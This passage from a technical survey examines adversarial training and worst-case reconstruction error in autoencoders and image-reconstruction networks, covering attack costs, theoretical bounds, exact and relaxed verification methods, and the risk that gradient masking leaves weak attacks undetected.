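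*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) compares purifiers, networks that clean an image before it goes to a classifier. Training on both clean and attacked images did worse than DISCO, an existing purifier trained only on attacked ones. However, the comparison measured the classifier's accuracy, and a purifier can lose fine detail without changing any label. Including some clean data still seems the safer default for an autoencoder whose output people will look at.

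### What the attacks cost

One attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. FGSM therefore doubles the computation needed for training, and k-step PGD multiplies it by about k + 1. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) gives the factor as pk + 1 when the attack covers only a fraction p of the inputs. The table counts passes per input for each weight update.

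| Training data | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each batch attacked | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Attacked inputs only | 2 | 8 |
| Clean and attacked version of every input | 3 | 9 |

The values in the last row fall to 2 and 8 if the attack starts at x and uses the perturbed-target loss, because the backward pass for the clean term also gives the first attack gradient.

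Measured training times are close to these counts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR10 classifier and 5,418 minutes for training with 7-step PGD, about seven times as long.

Training with FGSM is faster than training with PGD, but it can fail completely. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained CIFAR10 classifiers with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. After training with FGSM from the unmodified image, accuracy under this attack was 0%. The network had adapted to the one-step attack without becoming robust, a failure the paper calls catastrophic overfitting. Starting each FGSM step from a random point in the box raised the accuracy to 44%, but lengthening the step to 2ε, which always ends on the boundary of the box, brought it back to 0%. Training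 with 7-step PGD and the same engineering shortcuts reached 51%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Another reason an autoencoder needs the random start is that the clean-target gradient is close to zero at x in a well-trained network, and the perturbed-target gradient is zero there if the network reconstructs x exactly.

### Perturbations kept from one update to the next

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training obtains several attack steps without extra passes, because a single backward pass can compute the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input. The method uses the weight gradient to update the network and the input gradient to move the perturbation δ by one step. It repeats this m times on the same batch and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the classifier's accuracy under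 20-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% after ordinary 7-step PGD training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the method to reduce the computation needed for training.

Each step in δ uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, so the attack always lags slightly behind the network. When a new batch arrives, δ carries over to images it wasn't computed for. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why such a perturbation should suit the next batch, and suspected that it helped because it was nonzero. Their FGSM results support this, since starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42% accuracy, slightly less than the 44% from random starts. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead stores a separate perturbation for each image and resumes from it when that image appears in the next epoch.

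In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a persistent attack outside autoencoders, to help split a language model's weights into simple parts. In their "adversarial reconstruction loss", the attack searches for ways of switching off supposedly unneeded parts that most change the model's output. It keeps its settings across batches and updates them three times on each. They call this efficient but "not principled", because training might trap the attack in a poor local extremum, and they evaluate with a fresh attack and more steps.

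In principle, these savings also apply to autoencoders, because one backward pass through a reconstruction loss yields both gradients. However, the accuracy figures all come from classifiers.

### Return the attacked input, or the original?

When the target is the perturbed input, the ideal network copies every point in the ball, so its Jacobian J is the identity matrix there. Training with the clean target x instead teaches the network to remove the perturbation. The ideal network then returns x from every point in the ball, so J is zero.

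The two-number example separates these demands exactly. Recall that the network keeps the part of its input along u = (0.8, 0.6) and discards the part along v. For an attacked input x + δ,

perturbed-target loss = (v·x + v·δ)²,

clean-target loss = (v·x)² + (u·δ)².

When the target is the perturbed input, the loss depends only on the part of δ that the network removes, and when the target is the clean input, it depends only on the part that remains in the output.

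Böing, who found lower worst-case errors after adversarial training, tried both targets. The thesis presents the clean-target version as the loss of a denoising autoencoder with an attack in place of Gaussian noise. But Böing constructed the attacks using the ordinary reconstruction loss, so the clean-target networks didn't necessarily train on the worst inputs for their own loss.

Researchers have used both natural and attacked images as targets when pretraining models to fill in hidden parts of images. *MIMIR* (2023) trains the model to reconstruct the natural image from an attacked one, on the hypothesis that the internal representation must then discard the perturbation and keep the content. *AEMIM* (2024) adds a task whose targets are the attacked images, because they are harder to reconstruct than images with generic corruption. Both methods are designed to learn features useful for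 other tasks, so neither paper shows which target gives the better autoencoder.

Whether an autoencoder should reconstruct the clean input or the attacked one depends on whether unusual details in its input are likely to be real or added. A codec should normally reproduce the picture it receives, and training it with clean targets may teach it to erase faint texture that was in the scene. A denoiser or purifier is meant to remove added perturbations, so clean targets suit it.

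Even for a purifier, a small clean-target loss does not guarantee success. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can have zero clean error and almost zero clean-target loss under attack while a classifier that uses it remains easy to fool. In its counterexample, the classifier assigns high probability to the correct label on exact data points but low probability on slightly perturbed ones, so even a tiny leftover error can cause a misclassification.

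### The lowest error that each target allows

Training cannot remove all of the error under attack. We derived the following two bounds ourselves. The bound for perturbed targets applies an argument from *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) about autoencoders with too few latent dimensions.

It rests on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem: every continuous map from the surface of a ball in k + 1 dimensions to lists of k numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same value. For example, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, then at any moment some pair of opposite points has the same temperature and the same pressure.

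Let the input have n numbers and the code k < n, and let the encoder be continuous. Take any full ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x. By the theorem, its surface contains two opposite points, p = x + δ and q = x − δ, with the same code. (If k is less than n − 1, apply the theorem to a slice of the ball with k + 1 dimensions.) The decoder returns the same output y for both, so

‖p − y‖ + ‖q − y‖ ≥ ‖p − q‖ = 2ε,

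and at least one of the two errors is ε or more. The worst squared error in the ball is therefore at least ε², even if the network copies x perfectly.

A linear projection attains this bound. If it reconstructs x exactly, the error at x + δ is the length of the part of δ that it discards, which is at most ε. For data in a k-dimensional linear subspace, ordinary training of a linear autoencoder already finds such a projection, and adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget can't improve on it.

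The bound is higher for an ℓ∞ budget. We can divide the n input numbers into k + 1 groups of at least m each, where m is n/(k + 1) rounded down. Changes that shift all the numbers in a group by the same amount, up to ε, form a box with k + 1 dimensions, and the theorem also applies to its surface. Opposite points on the surface differ by 2ε in every number of at least one group, so they are at least 2ε√m apart, and the error at one of them is at least ε√m.

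For MNIST with a 16-number code, n = 784 and m = 46. With ε = 0.1, the worst squared error in every full box is at least 0.01 × 46 = 0.46. Pixels can't go below 0 or above 1, so a real attack has less room. Each pixel can still move over a range of at least ε, so a box of half the width still fits, and the bound falls to a quarter of 0.46, about 0.12.

The argument holds for any decoder but requires a continuous, deterministic encoder. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) applies the same theorem to the memory of recurrent networks and notes that its bound doesn't cover expected errors under randomised encoders, or encodings that jump between a finite number of values. The forced error may also fall on a point that looks nothing like real data, where it could be harmless.

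Even on the data themselves, a continuous autoencoder can have a small average error but an unavoidably large error at some points. Suppose the data fill a circle of radius 1 and the code is a single number. Some pair of opposite points must share a code, and therefore an output, so the error at one of them is at least 1. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that the mean error can still be made arbitrarily small when the code has as many numbers as the data have dimensions, provided the data are bounded and spread out continuously. As the mean error shrinks, the large errors are confined to a shorter arc, across which the output must change rapidly from one side of the circle to the other.

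Their earlier paper, *Why should autoencoders work?* (2023), adds that limiting how fast the output can change sets a minimum size for the region where the autoencoder fails. Clean-target training penalises rapid changes near the data, so it may well enlarge that region on such data.

The clean target has a different limit, with or without a bottleneck. Suppose a point z lies in the balls around two training points, a and b. The network has one output for z, but its target is a when the attacker starts from a, and b when the attacker starts from b. By the triangle inequality, the larger of the two errors is at least half the distance between a and b. The midpoint minimizes this larger error, so adversarial training with too large a budget should blur similar inputs together.

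With an ℓ2 budget, the balls overlap only if a and b are within 2ε of each other, so the overlap can force an error of at most ε. With an ℓ∞ budget, the forced error can be much larger. For example, two photographs of a plain wall, one brighter by 16/255 in every colour value, have touching boxes at ε = 8/255. At 512 by 512 pixels, their Euclidean distance is 16/255 × √786,432, or about 56, so the error on one of them must be at least half that, or about 28.

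If none of the balls overlap, a sufficiently flexible network can reach zero clean-target loss on the training set. It can give each ball its own code and return the ball's centre, even if the code is a single number. Because this is memorisation, the training loss would be a poor guide to the error on new inputs. With the perturbed target, even memorising the training set can't bring the worst-case error below the Borsuk–Ulam bound.

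### Which details the network gives up

A bottleneck forces the network to discard something, and the attack's norm influences what. Take a linear autoencoder that discards a single direction, the unit vector v. Its perturbed-target loss at x + δ is (v·x + v·δ)², as in the two-number example. With an ℓ∞ budget, v·δ can take any value between −ε‖v‖₁ and +ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The attacker chooses the sign that agrees with v·x, and the worst loss is

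(|v·x| + ε‖v‖₁)².

For x = (1, 0.5), v = (0.6, −0.8) and ε = 0.1, this is (0.2 + 0.14)² = 0.1156, the same value that FGSM gave. The formula is a special case of one in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), with v in place of the regression coefficients and zero as the value to predict.

In regression, training can reduce the penalty by making the coefficients smaller, but here v must have Euclidean length 1, so training can only change its direction. The norm ‖v‖₁ is smallest, at 1, when v points along a single coordinate, and largest, at √n, when v is spread evenly over all n. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget therefore favours discarding a few input coordinates entirely over discarding a faint pattern across many.

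The worst-case loss can depend heavily on which direction an autoencoder discards. Suppose an MNIST autoencoder has a 783-number code and must discard one direction, given by a unit vector v. Ordinary training might discard a pattern spread evenly over all 784 pixels if that pattern hardly varies in the data. Then ‖v‖₁ = 28, and with ε = 0.1 the worst loss is at least 2.8² = 7.84, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. If the autoencoder discards a single pixel instead, the worst loss is at most (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21, and only 0.01 if that pixel is always black.

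An ℓ2 budget does not favor particular directions in this way, since the worst loss is (|v·x| + ε)² for every unit vector v. When the autoencoder discards several directions, the ℓ2 formula still holds with |v·x| replaced by the length of the discarded part of x. The ℓ∞ case no longer has a simple formula, because maximizing a general sum of squares over the corners of a box is NP-hard.

Clean targets can also make the network weaken a direction that it has room to keep. Let the two-number network scale its output by a factor s, so that f(x) = s(u·x)u. With the perturbed target, s = 1 is always best. With the clean target, the worst loss for s between 0 and 1 is

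(v·x)² + ((1 − s)|u·x| + sε‖u‖₁)².

Averaging the loss over the data and differentiating at s = 1 shows that s = 1 is best as long as the mean of |u·x| is at least ε‖u‖₁. For larger ε, training reduces s because the attacker can change the code by more than its typical size. If the mean of |u·x| is 1.1 and ‖u‖₁ is 1.4, this happens once ε exceeds about 0.79. By contrast, random noise of any strength makes some shrinkage worthwhile.

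## How do we know that an attack has found the worst case?

The error that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and we can't tell from the attack how far it is below the true value. Other methods bound the worst-case error from below or from above.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | A lower bound, usually far too low |
| Gradient attack | A lower bound, usually higher than sampling gives |
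| Exact verification | The worst-case error, to a chosen accuracy |
| Relaxed verification | An upper bound, sometimes far too high |

The difference between the attacked error and the worst-case error matters most when we compare two networks. Suppose the attacked error is 0.9 before adversarial training and 0.3 afterwards. The worst-case error may still be the same or even higher. To prove that it fell, we need an upper bound below 0.9 on the trained network's worst-case error.

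### Exact verification with a solver

Böing and colleagues' exact method, QUGA ("quality guarantees for autoencoders"), replaces the search for a maximum with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the region contains an input with an error above τ. The network may contain only linear neurons and ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

1. Give every neuron a variable, and write down how it depends on the previous layer. A linear neuron needs one equation. A ReLU neuron needs an equation for s and a rule that its output is 0 if s < 0 and s otherwise.
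2. Describe the region with linear inequalities. A box needs two for each input.
3. Require an error above τ. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means that xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ > τ or f(x)ᵢ − xᵢ > τ for at least one coordinate i.
4. Ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, whether any values satisfy all of these conditions. A solution contains an input with an error above τ. If there is no solution, no input in the region has an error above τ.
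5. Double τ until there is no solution, or halve it until there is one. Then keep testing the midpoint between the highest τ with a solution and the lowest τ without one. Stop when the gap is less than twice the desired accuracy, and return the midpoint.

The method also works with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute errors. The squared Euclidean error would require non-linear arithmetic, which Böing and colleagues consider too slow.

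For the two-number autoencoder, we can search the box with ε = 0.1 around (1, 0.5), using an accuracy of 0.025 and a starting value of τ = 0.2. At that τ, one solution is (1.1, 0.4), since its output is (0.896, 0.672) and the second coordinate is off by 0.272. There is no solution at 0.4 or 0.3, one at 0.25, and none at 0.275. The search then stops and returns 0.2625, which is within 0.025 of the true value, 0.272. Computing the error at each input the solver returns would often speed up the search, because that error can be well above the τ being tested.

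### What the solver found and sampling missed

Böing and colleagues tested QUGA on networks with 35 inputs, five hidden ReLU neurons and 35 linear outputs. Their synthetic data contained sine waves with periods of 35 and 105 steps, one and three times the length of the input window. They compared QUGA's result, at an accuracy of 0.025, with the largest error among random points from the same region.

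| Region | QUGA | Sampling | Sampling as a share of QUGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wave | 0.297 | 0.211 | 71% |
| Long wave, beginning | 0.422 | 0.255 | 60% |
| Long wave, middle | 0.297 | 0.214 | 72% |
| Long wave, end | 0.266 | 0.189 | 71% |

The heartbeat recordings, from the ECG5000 dataset, gave eight regions, one for each of four time windows in each of two classes. QUGA's values ranged from 0.766 to 1.453, and sampling's from 0.546 to 1.255. In each region, sampling found between 71% and 87% of the QUGA value. In all twelve regions, the gap between the QUGA and sampling values is at least three times the accuracy.

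All twelve QUGA figures are odd multiples of 1/64, rounded to three decimals. Bisection produces such values if it starts from a power of two and stops at an interval 1/32 wide, so the true errors are probably within 1/64, or about 0.016, of the figures. This would also explain why two of the sine regions have the same value, 0.297, although their exact worst-case errors may well differ.

Böing notes that the estimate from sampling did not rise with more computing time and that the worst inputs usually lay at a corner of the region. Random points rarely come near a corner in 35 dimensions. Suppose the error at one output depends linearly on all 35 inputs, with equal weight on each. For uniformly random points in the box, the error at the worst corner is then √(3 × 35), or about 10, standard deviations above the average. The largest error among a million random points is typically only about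 five standard deviations above the average, which is half of the possible increase. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the error at the worst corner is almost 50 standard deviations above the average, and a million samples would find about a tenth of the possible increase.

This comparison shows only how much sampling misses. On such small networks, gradient attacks such as PGD would probably come much closer to the QUGA values because they move directly toward the corners.

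An upper bound can also give guarantees that no attack can. If the ℓ∞ worst-case error in a region is at most e, every input in the region has a reconstruction within e of the region. Böing and colleagues widened the regions around the two heartbeat classes by their error bounds. In the last of the four windows, the widened regions stayed separate, so no input from one region can have the same reconstruction, or the same code, as an input from the other. In the first three windows, the widened regions overlapped, which rules out this guarantee but doesn't prove that the network confuses the classes.

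In follow-up work that Böing describes, the solver also searches for the smallest error in a region. This search requires every coordinate's error to be below τ, whereas the search for the largest error needs at least one coordinate to meet its condition. Repeatedly splitting a region until its smallest and largest errors are close produces a map of where the autoencoder reconstructs well, but this can take a very large number of solver runs.

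The main obstacle to verification is the size of the network. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so five neurons have at most 32 combinations of states, while 200 have up to about 10⁶⁰. Many combinations never occur within a given region, and good solvers rule out others quickly, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Böing and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver, and found it too slow for MNIST or CIFAR10. Böing later measured rising running times on networks with 100 to 200 ReLU neurons and developed a training method that makes verification faster.

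### Upper bounds from relaxed verification

Relaxed verification encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which avoids going through the combinations. If s is between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(s) is at least s/2 and at most (s + 1)/2. A linear function is easy to maximise over a box, so the bounds for all the neurons together give an upper bound on the error.

The bound can be much too high. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) copies any single number perfectly. For x between −1 and 1, however, the two lines give only

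x − f(x) ≤ x − x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The relaxed bound on the error is 0.5, although the true error is 0 everywhere. Splitting the interval at 0 lowers the bound to 0, because on each half one neuron is always active and the other always inactive, so both are linear.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines such bounds with splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier tries to prove that a function F is positive throughout a box. It computes a linear lower bound on F, checks the minimum of that bound, and splits the box if the result is inconclusive. A GPU can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once. To bound an ℓ∞ reconstruction error by τ, one would apply this method to τ − (xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ) and τ + (xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ) for every coordinate i.

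α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The largest image classifier among the benchmarks has 138 million parameters, though some of its tests change only one pixel. A much smaller benchmark, LinearizeNN, comes close to what an autoencoder needs. It concerns an aircraft-taxiing controller with four inputs, and the property to prove has the form

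Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u.

If A is the identity matrix, b is zero, and the margins l and u are −τ and τ in every coordinate, this means exactly that no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than τ. The benchmark needed an added connection that carries the input to the output layer, because the competition's specification format couldn't relate the two. A new version of the format, released in 2026, supports such linear constraints. Software that can check autoencoders much larger than QUGA's therefore seems to be available, but the competition still mostly tests classifiers and controllers.

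Variational autoencoders are harder to analyze because their codes are random. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) addresses this with a support set, which contains the random code with at least a chosen probability for every input in the ball. The decoder's largest error on this set is an upper bound on the worst-case error at that probability level. Since the decoder is deterministic, existing verifiers can compute such a bound. The error function in the paper's theorem takes only the decoder's output, so it suits a fixed target, such as the clean image. The perturbed-target loss would also need the attacked input.

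Verifiers can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, includes properties with planted counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, so a verifier that returns "proved" for one of these properties must be faulty. The benchmark also shows why PGD alone is not enough, since a counterexample may exist even when PGD fails to find one.

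### When the attack's gradient fades

For most autoencoders in use, attacks are still the main source of evidence about the worst case. These attacks can fail because of gradient masking, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2021) defines as a defence's tendency, intended or not, to make the network's gradients less useful. The inputs that cause large errors still exist, but gradient attacks no longer find them.

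Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *GRILL*, argue that autoencoders can have this problem even without a defence. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn. The singular values of a Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along perpendicular directions. If a singular value is 0.001, the part of the gradient in the corresponding direction shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

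A small gradient along a direction wouldn't mislead an attack on a purely linear network, because moving in that direction really would have little effect. In a non-linear network, the Jacobian describes the network's behavior only near a point. A decoder may hardly respond to small changes in the code but react strongly once the code has moved further. PGD's sign step ignores the overall size of the gradient, so it can cope with uniform shrinkage, but it can't recover a direction whose contribution is outweighed by larger parts of the gradient.

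The remedy in *GRILL* is to maximise a product of distances. Write D_code for the distance between the codes of x′ and x, and D_out for the distance between their outputs. The simplest version maximises D_code · D_out. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the gradient points in the direction

∇D_code / D_code + ∇D_out / D_out.

Suppose D_code is 0.5 with a gradient of length 1, while D_out is 0.0001 with a gradient of length 0.0002. If the attack added the distances, the output would have almost no influence on the direction of the step. If it multiplies them, the gradient is the sum of two terms, each of length 0.0001, so both distances influence the direction equally. This gradient is tiny, but the attack uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps so that the gradient's overall size has little effect.

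The full version includes the distance D_k between the activations after each layer k:

D_out · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ₋₁),

where n is the number of layers. If the signal fades in one layer, distances measured before that layer still provide a direction.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested the attack on five image autoencoders. β-VAE, TC-VAE and NVAE are variational, DiffAE decodes with a diffusion model, and MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images. For each model, they searched for one perturbation, within an ℓ∞ budget, to add to all 2,000 test images. They then repeated the test with a defence that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampling to move each code towards more likely values. For this test, they used adaptive attacks that took the defence into account. The table gives the change in mean output distance relative to the best baseline, which attacked either the output or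 the code.

| Model | Budgets | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 0.035 to 0.05 | +38% to +57% | +78% to +102% |
| DiffAE | 0.21 to 0.30 | +14% to +16% | 0% to +15% |
| TC-VAE | 0.05 to 0.07 | +2% to +13% | +25% to +35% |
| β-VAE | 0.05 to 0.07 | −5% to +4% | +51% to +78% |
| MAE | 0.05 to 0.09 | −1% to 0% | −2% to +1% |

Without the defence, the gains largely follow the singular values. NVAE has near-zero singular values in many layers, DiffAE has them mainly in the last layer of the encoder, and the other three models have no extreme cases. On NVAE, the new attack did more damage with a budget of 0.035 than the baselines did with 0.05. However, the comparison is less complete for NVAE and DiffAE. Decoding takes a lot of computation in these two models, so the only baseline was the attack on the code, and the new attack also used only the encoder. An attack on the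 output could have narrowed the gap.

The defence results show how a weak attack can make a protective measure look effective. For the β-VAE with a budget of 0.07, the defence reduced the output distance from 14.68 to 6.83 under the baseline attack, but only from 14.61 to 12.13 under the new attack. For NVAE with a budget of 0.04, the defence reduced the distance from 37.64 to 29.51 under the baseline attack, but it gave no protection against the new attack, which reached 58.97 without the defence and 59.61 with it.

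Even the higher figures are lower bounds on the worst-case error, because they come from a single perturbation that has to work on every image. A perturbation designed for each image separately could do more damage.

These figures also measure output displacement, not reconstruction error. Fading gradients affect an attack on the perturbed-target loss differently. When the Jacobian J of the whole network vanishes, the gradient of this loss, 2(I − J)ᵀ(x′ − f(x′)), becomes twice the residual, and the attack pushes the input away from the output as if the output were fixed. The loss rises at every step, so the attack seems to be working, but it isn't searching for inputs that would make the output change sharply.

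### Checking an attack after adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points where the attack ends. It may do this by improving reconstruction throughout the ball, or by changing the network's gradients so that the attack ends at a point with low error. The error measured under attack falls in both cases. In an extreme example of the second, FGSM training left Wong and colleagues' classifiers with 0% accuracy under PGD. *GRILL* shows that autoencoders' gradients can fade enough for an attack to miss large failures, though it doesn't show that adversarial training causes this.

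*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes that if a classifier is robust, switching to a stronger attack should not greatly reduce its accuracy. Similarly, a stronger attack on a robust autoencoder should not greatly increase its reconstruction error under attack. Several checks follow from this, and most need no new software.

- Increase the number of steps and restarts until the attacked error levels off. For comparison, one of the competition's benchmarks uses PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts to screen out easy cases. Levelling off is necessary but not sufficient, since the baseline attacks on NVAE also levelled off, far below what the product attack found.
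- Compare attacks whose order is predictable. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones, and a larger budget should never give a smaller error. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* lists these as signs of healthy gradients.
- Attack other objectives, including the output displacement, the code distance and the product from *GRILL*, then compute the reconstruction error at every endpoint. Any input in the ball gives a valid lower bound, whichever loss led to it, so the evaluator can keep the largest error found for each image.
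- Transfer attacks from another network. Perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained autoencoder should do less damage to the adversarially trained one than a direct attack does. If they do more, the direct attack is failing. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) used transferred attacks to look for masking in classifiers with an autoencoder in front, and concluded that masking did not explain the autoencoder's protective effect.
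- Try a budget so large that the answer is obvious. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, an attack can turn every image into the same plain grey, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* expects a classifier's accuracy to drop to 0%. An autoencoder returns a single picture g for that grey input. The attacked clean-target loss for an image x should therefore be at least ‖x − g‖².
- Compare the result with a theoretical minimum. For the MNIST autoencoder with a 16-number code, the Borsuk–Ulam bound above was about 0.12 at ε = 0.1. If an attack on the perturbed-target loss reports less than that for any image, it has missed something.

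A verifier provides the most direct test, but only on small models. One can train a small ReLU autoencoder with and without adversarial training, compute the exact worst-case error of each version with a method such as QUGA, and run PGD on the same regions with the same error norm. If PGD finds 95% of the exact error for the ordinary network but only 60% for the adversarially trained one, part of the apparent improvement is masking. If it finds 95% for both, the attack is reliable at that size, although a deeper network could still contain the kind of layer that weakened the baseline attacks on NVAE.

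## Does it lower errors in plain autoencoders and image-reconstruction networks?

The most direct test on plain autoencoders is Minh Bang Vu's unpublished 2023 master's thesis at TU Dortmund, *Adversarial training for unsupervised neural networks*. Böing summarises the results in a dissertation from the same university. Vu ran FGSM and PGD on the perturbed-target loss and tried both training targets. Worst-case errors fell substantially on every dataset with both attacks, and the whole error distribution shifted towards smaller errors.

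These results are encouraging, but the summary is too short for anyone to check them. It omits the figures, the datasets, the networks, the attack budgets and how Vu measured the worst-case error. If Vu used QUGA, the exact method from the same chapter, the worst-case error did fall, but the networks must have been very small. If Vu used FGSM or PGD, the measured error could have fallen because the attacks became less effective at finding the worst case. It is also unclear whether the error distribution covers clean inputs, attacked inputs or both.

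Worst-case error could fall substantially in networks small enough for QUGA. By the Borsuk–Ulam argument, the lowest possible worst-case error in the ℓ∞ norm is half the width of the box, which is 0.1 for Böing's sine waves and 0.25 for the heartbeats. The ordinarily trained networks had worst-case errors between 2.7 and 5.8 times these minimums. However, a network that reached the minimum might reconstruct the data poorly.

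### Why might the errors fall?

Böing suggests that autoencoders have weak spots and that attacked inputs focus training on them. Other explanations also fit the same summary. The attacked inputs may just make the training data more varied, the adversarially trained networks may have had more weight updates, or training may have weakened the gradients that the attacks follow.

| Explanation | Could it lower the clean error? | Could it lower a verified worst-case error? | Control experiment |
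|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer weak spots | Yes | Yes | Train on random changes of the same size, which should help less |
| More varied data | Yes, on new data | Yes | Train on random changes of the same size, which should help equally |
| Longer training | Yes, if ordinary training stopped early | Possibly | Give ordinary training the same number of updates |
| Weaker gradients | No | No | Use a verifier or attacks transferred from another network |

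Ordinary training minimises the clean error on the training set, so no other method can achieve a lower error there once ordinary training has reached its minimum. If the clean error is lower after adversarial training, either ordinary training had stopped short of its minimum, or the comparison used new data and the ordinary network had overfitted. The networks that Böing verified have only 390 weights and biases. If Vu's networks were similarly small, they had little capacity to overfit, and incomplete training would be the first explanation to rule out.

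The weak-spot explanation can work only for non-linear networks, where a small change may sharply raise the error around an input that the network copies well. For a linear autoencoder that projects its input, the worst squared error in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε is (r + ε)², where r is the distance between the clean input and its reconstruction. The clean error therefore determines the worst error in the ball, so there are no hidden weak spots to find. The attack also searches around every training input instead of picking out those with the largest errors, and in this linear case adversarial training gives the worst clean inputs relatively less weight than ordinary training does. For two inputs with r = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the derivative of the squared error with respect to r is four times as large for the second input in ordinary training, but only 2.5 times as large in adversarial training with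 ε = 0.1.

### Recovering images from compressed measurements

More detailed results exist for image-reconstruction networks, which recover a picture from incomplete or degraded data, such as MRI measurements. In *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) compressed each image x with a fixed matrix A and trained a convolutional network f to recover x from Ax. Together, A and f form an autoencoder with a fixed linear encoder. The matrix reduced the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 100 measurements, and the 12,288 colour values of a CelebA face to 1,000.

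The attack changes the measurements instead of the image, so it tests only the decoder. The researchers chose it because attacks on the image can miss a serious instability. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, the measurement process A keeps the first and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the decoder f inverts A exactly. Changing the second number of the image by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, while changing the second measurement by the same amount changes the output by 1.

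Running PGD on every image throughout training would have taken too much computation, so Raj and colleagues trained a second network, G, to produce the perturbation in one pass. The training of f minimises

‖x − f(Ax)‖² + λ₁‖x − f(Ax + G(Ax))‖²,

while the training of G maximises the second term, with a penalty on large perturbations. The weight λ₁ was 1 for MNIST and 3 for CelebA, and the nominal ℓ2 budgets were 2 and 3. For testing, they replaced G with a PGD attack on each test image and averaged the errors it found. This is a sensible check, since a network that could withstand only G's perturbations would do badly against PGD.

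They compared adversarial training with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, and a Parseval network, whose layers are constrained to limit how much they amplify changes. When A was a random Gaussian matrix, adversarial training gave the lowest error at every attack strength, including zero. Its lead stayed roughly constant as the attacks grew stronger, so they added about as much error to the adversarially trained network as to the others. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from better reconstruction without an attack.

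The results were different when A consisted of rows from a discrete cosine transform (DCT) matrix. All the networks had nearly the same clean error, but as the attacks grew stronger, the adversarially trained networks had increasingly lower error than the others. The DCT matrices preserve some directions of the image much better than others. Their condition numbers (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) were 8.9 and 7.9, compared with about 2 for the Gaussian matrices.

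A linear version of the problem helps to explain the DCT result. Let f multiply the measurements by a matrix B, let the data have zero mean and identity covariance, and let the attacker add the same δ to the measurements of every image. The training objective then becomes

(1 + λ)‖BA − I‖² + λε²q²,

where λ is the weight of the attacked term, ‖·‖² sums the squared entries of a matrix, and q is the largest factor by which B amplifies any change. The attacker gets the most damage by spending the whole budget in the direction of that largest factor. An exact inverse amplifies each direction by 1/s, where s is the corresponding singular value of A, so the smallest singular values cause the most trouble. Raj and colleagues prove that the best B keeps the factor 1/s for the larger singular values and lowers the factors for the m smallest to a common cap,

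q = (s₁ + … + s_m) / (s₁² + … + s_m² + ε²λ/(1 + λ)).

With singular values of 0.1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the cap is 6.7, compared with a factor of 10 for the exact inverse. The mean squared error under attack falls from 1 to 0.56, and the clean error rises from 0 to 0.11. If both singular values were 1, the cap would be 0.998 and training would change almost nothing. In a simulation with signals of 20 numbers, the trained matrix differed from the predicted one by 2.4%.

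This analysis cannot explain the lower clean error with Gaussian matrices, because the cap never lowers the clean error. Raj and colleagues conclude that adversarial training acted as a regulariser there, reducing overfitting. The analysis also assumes a weaker attacker than the one in their tests, who can choose a separate δ for each image and align it with the error that the image already has.

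### Deblurring

Agnihotri and colleagues trained deblurring networks with FGSM on half of each batch. This raised the networks' clean errors, as the earlier PSNR figures showed, but lowered their errors under attack by much more. The size of that reduction varied widely between networks. They were trained on 2,103 GoPro photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the target was always the sharp photograph. The table gives the PSNR in decibels on 1,111 test photographs under PGD with about the same budget. A gain of 10 dB means the squared error is one tenth as large.

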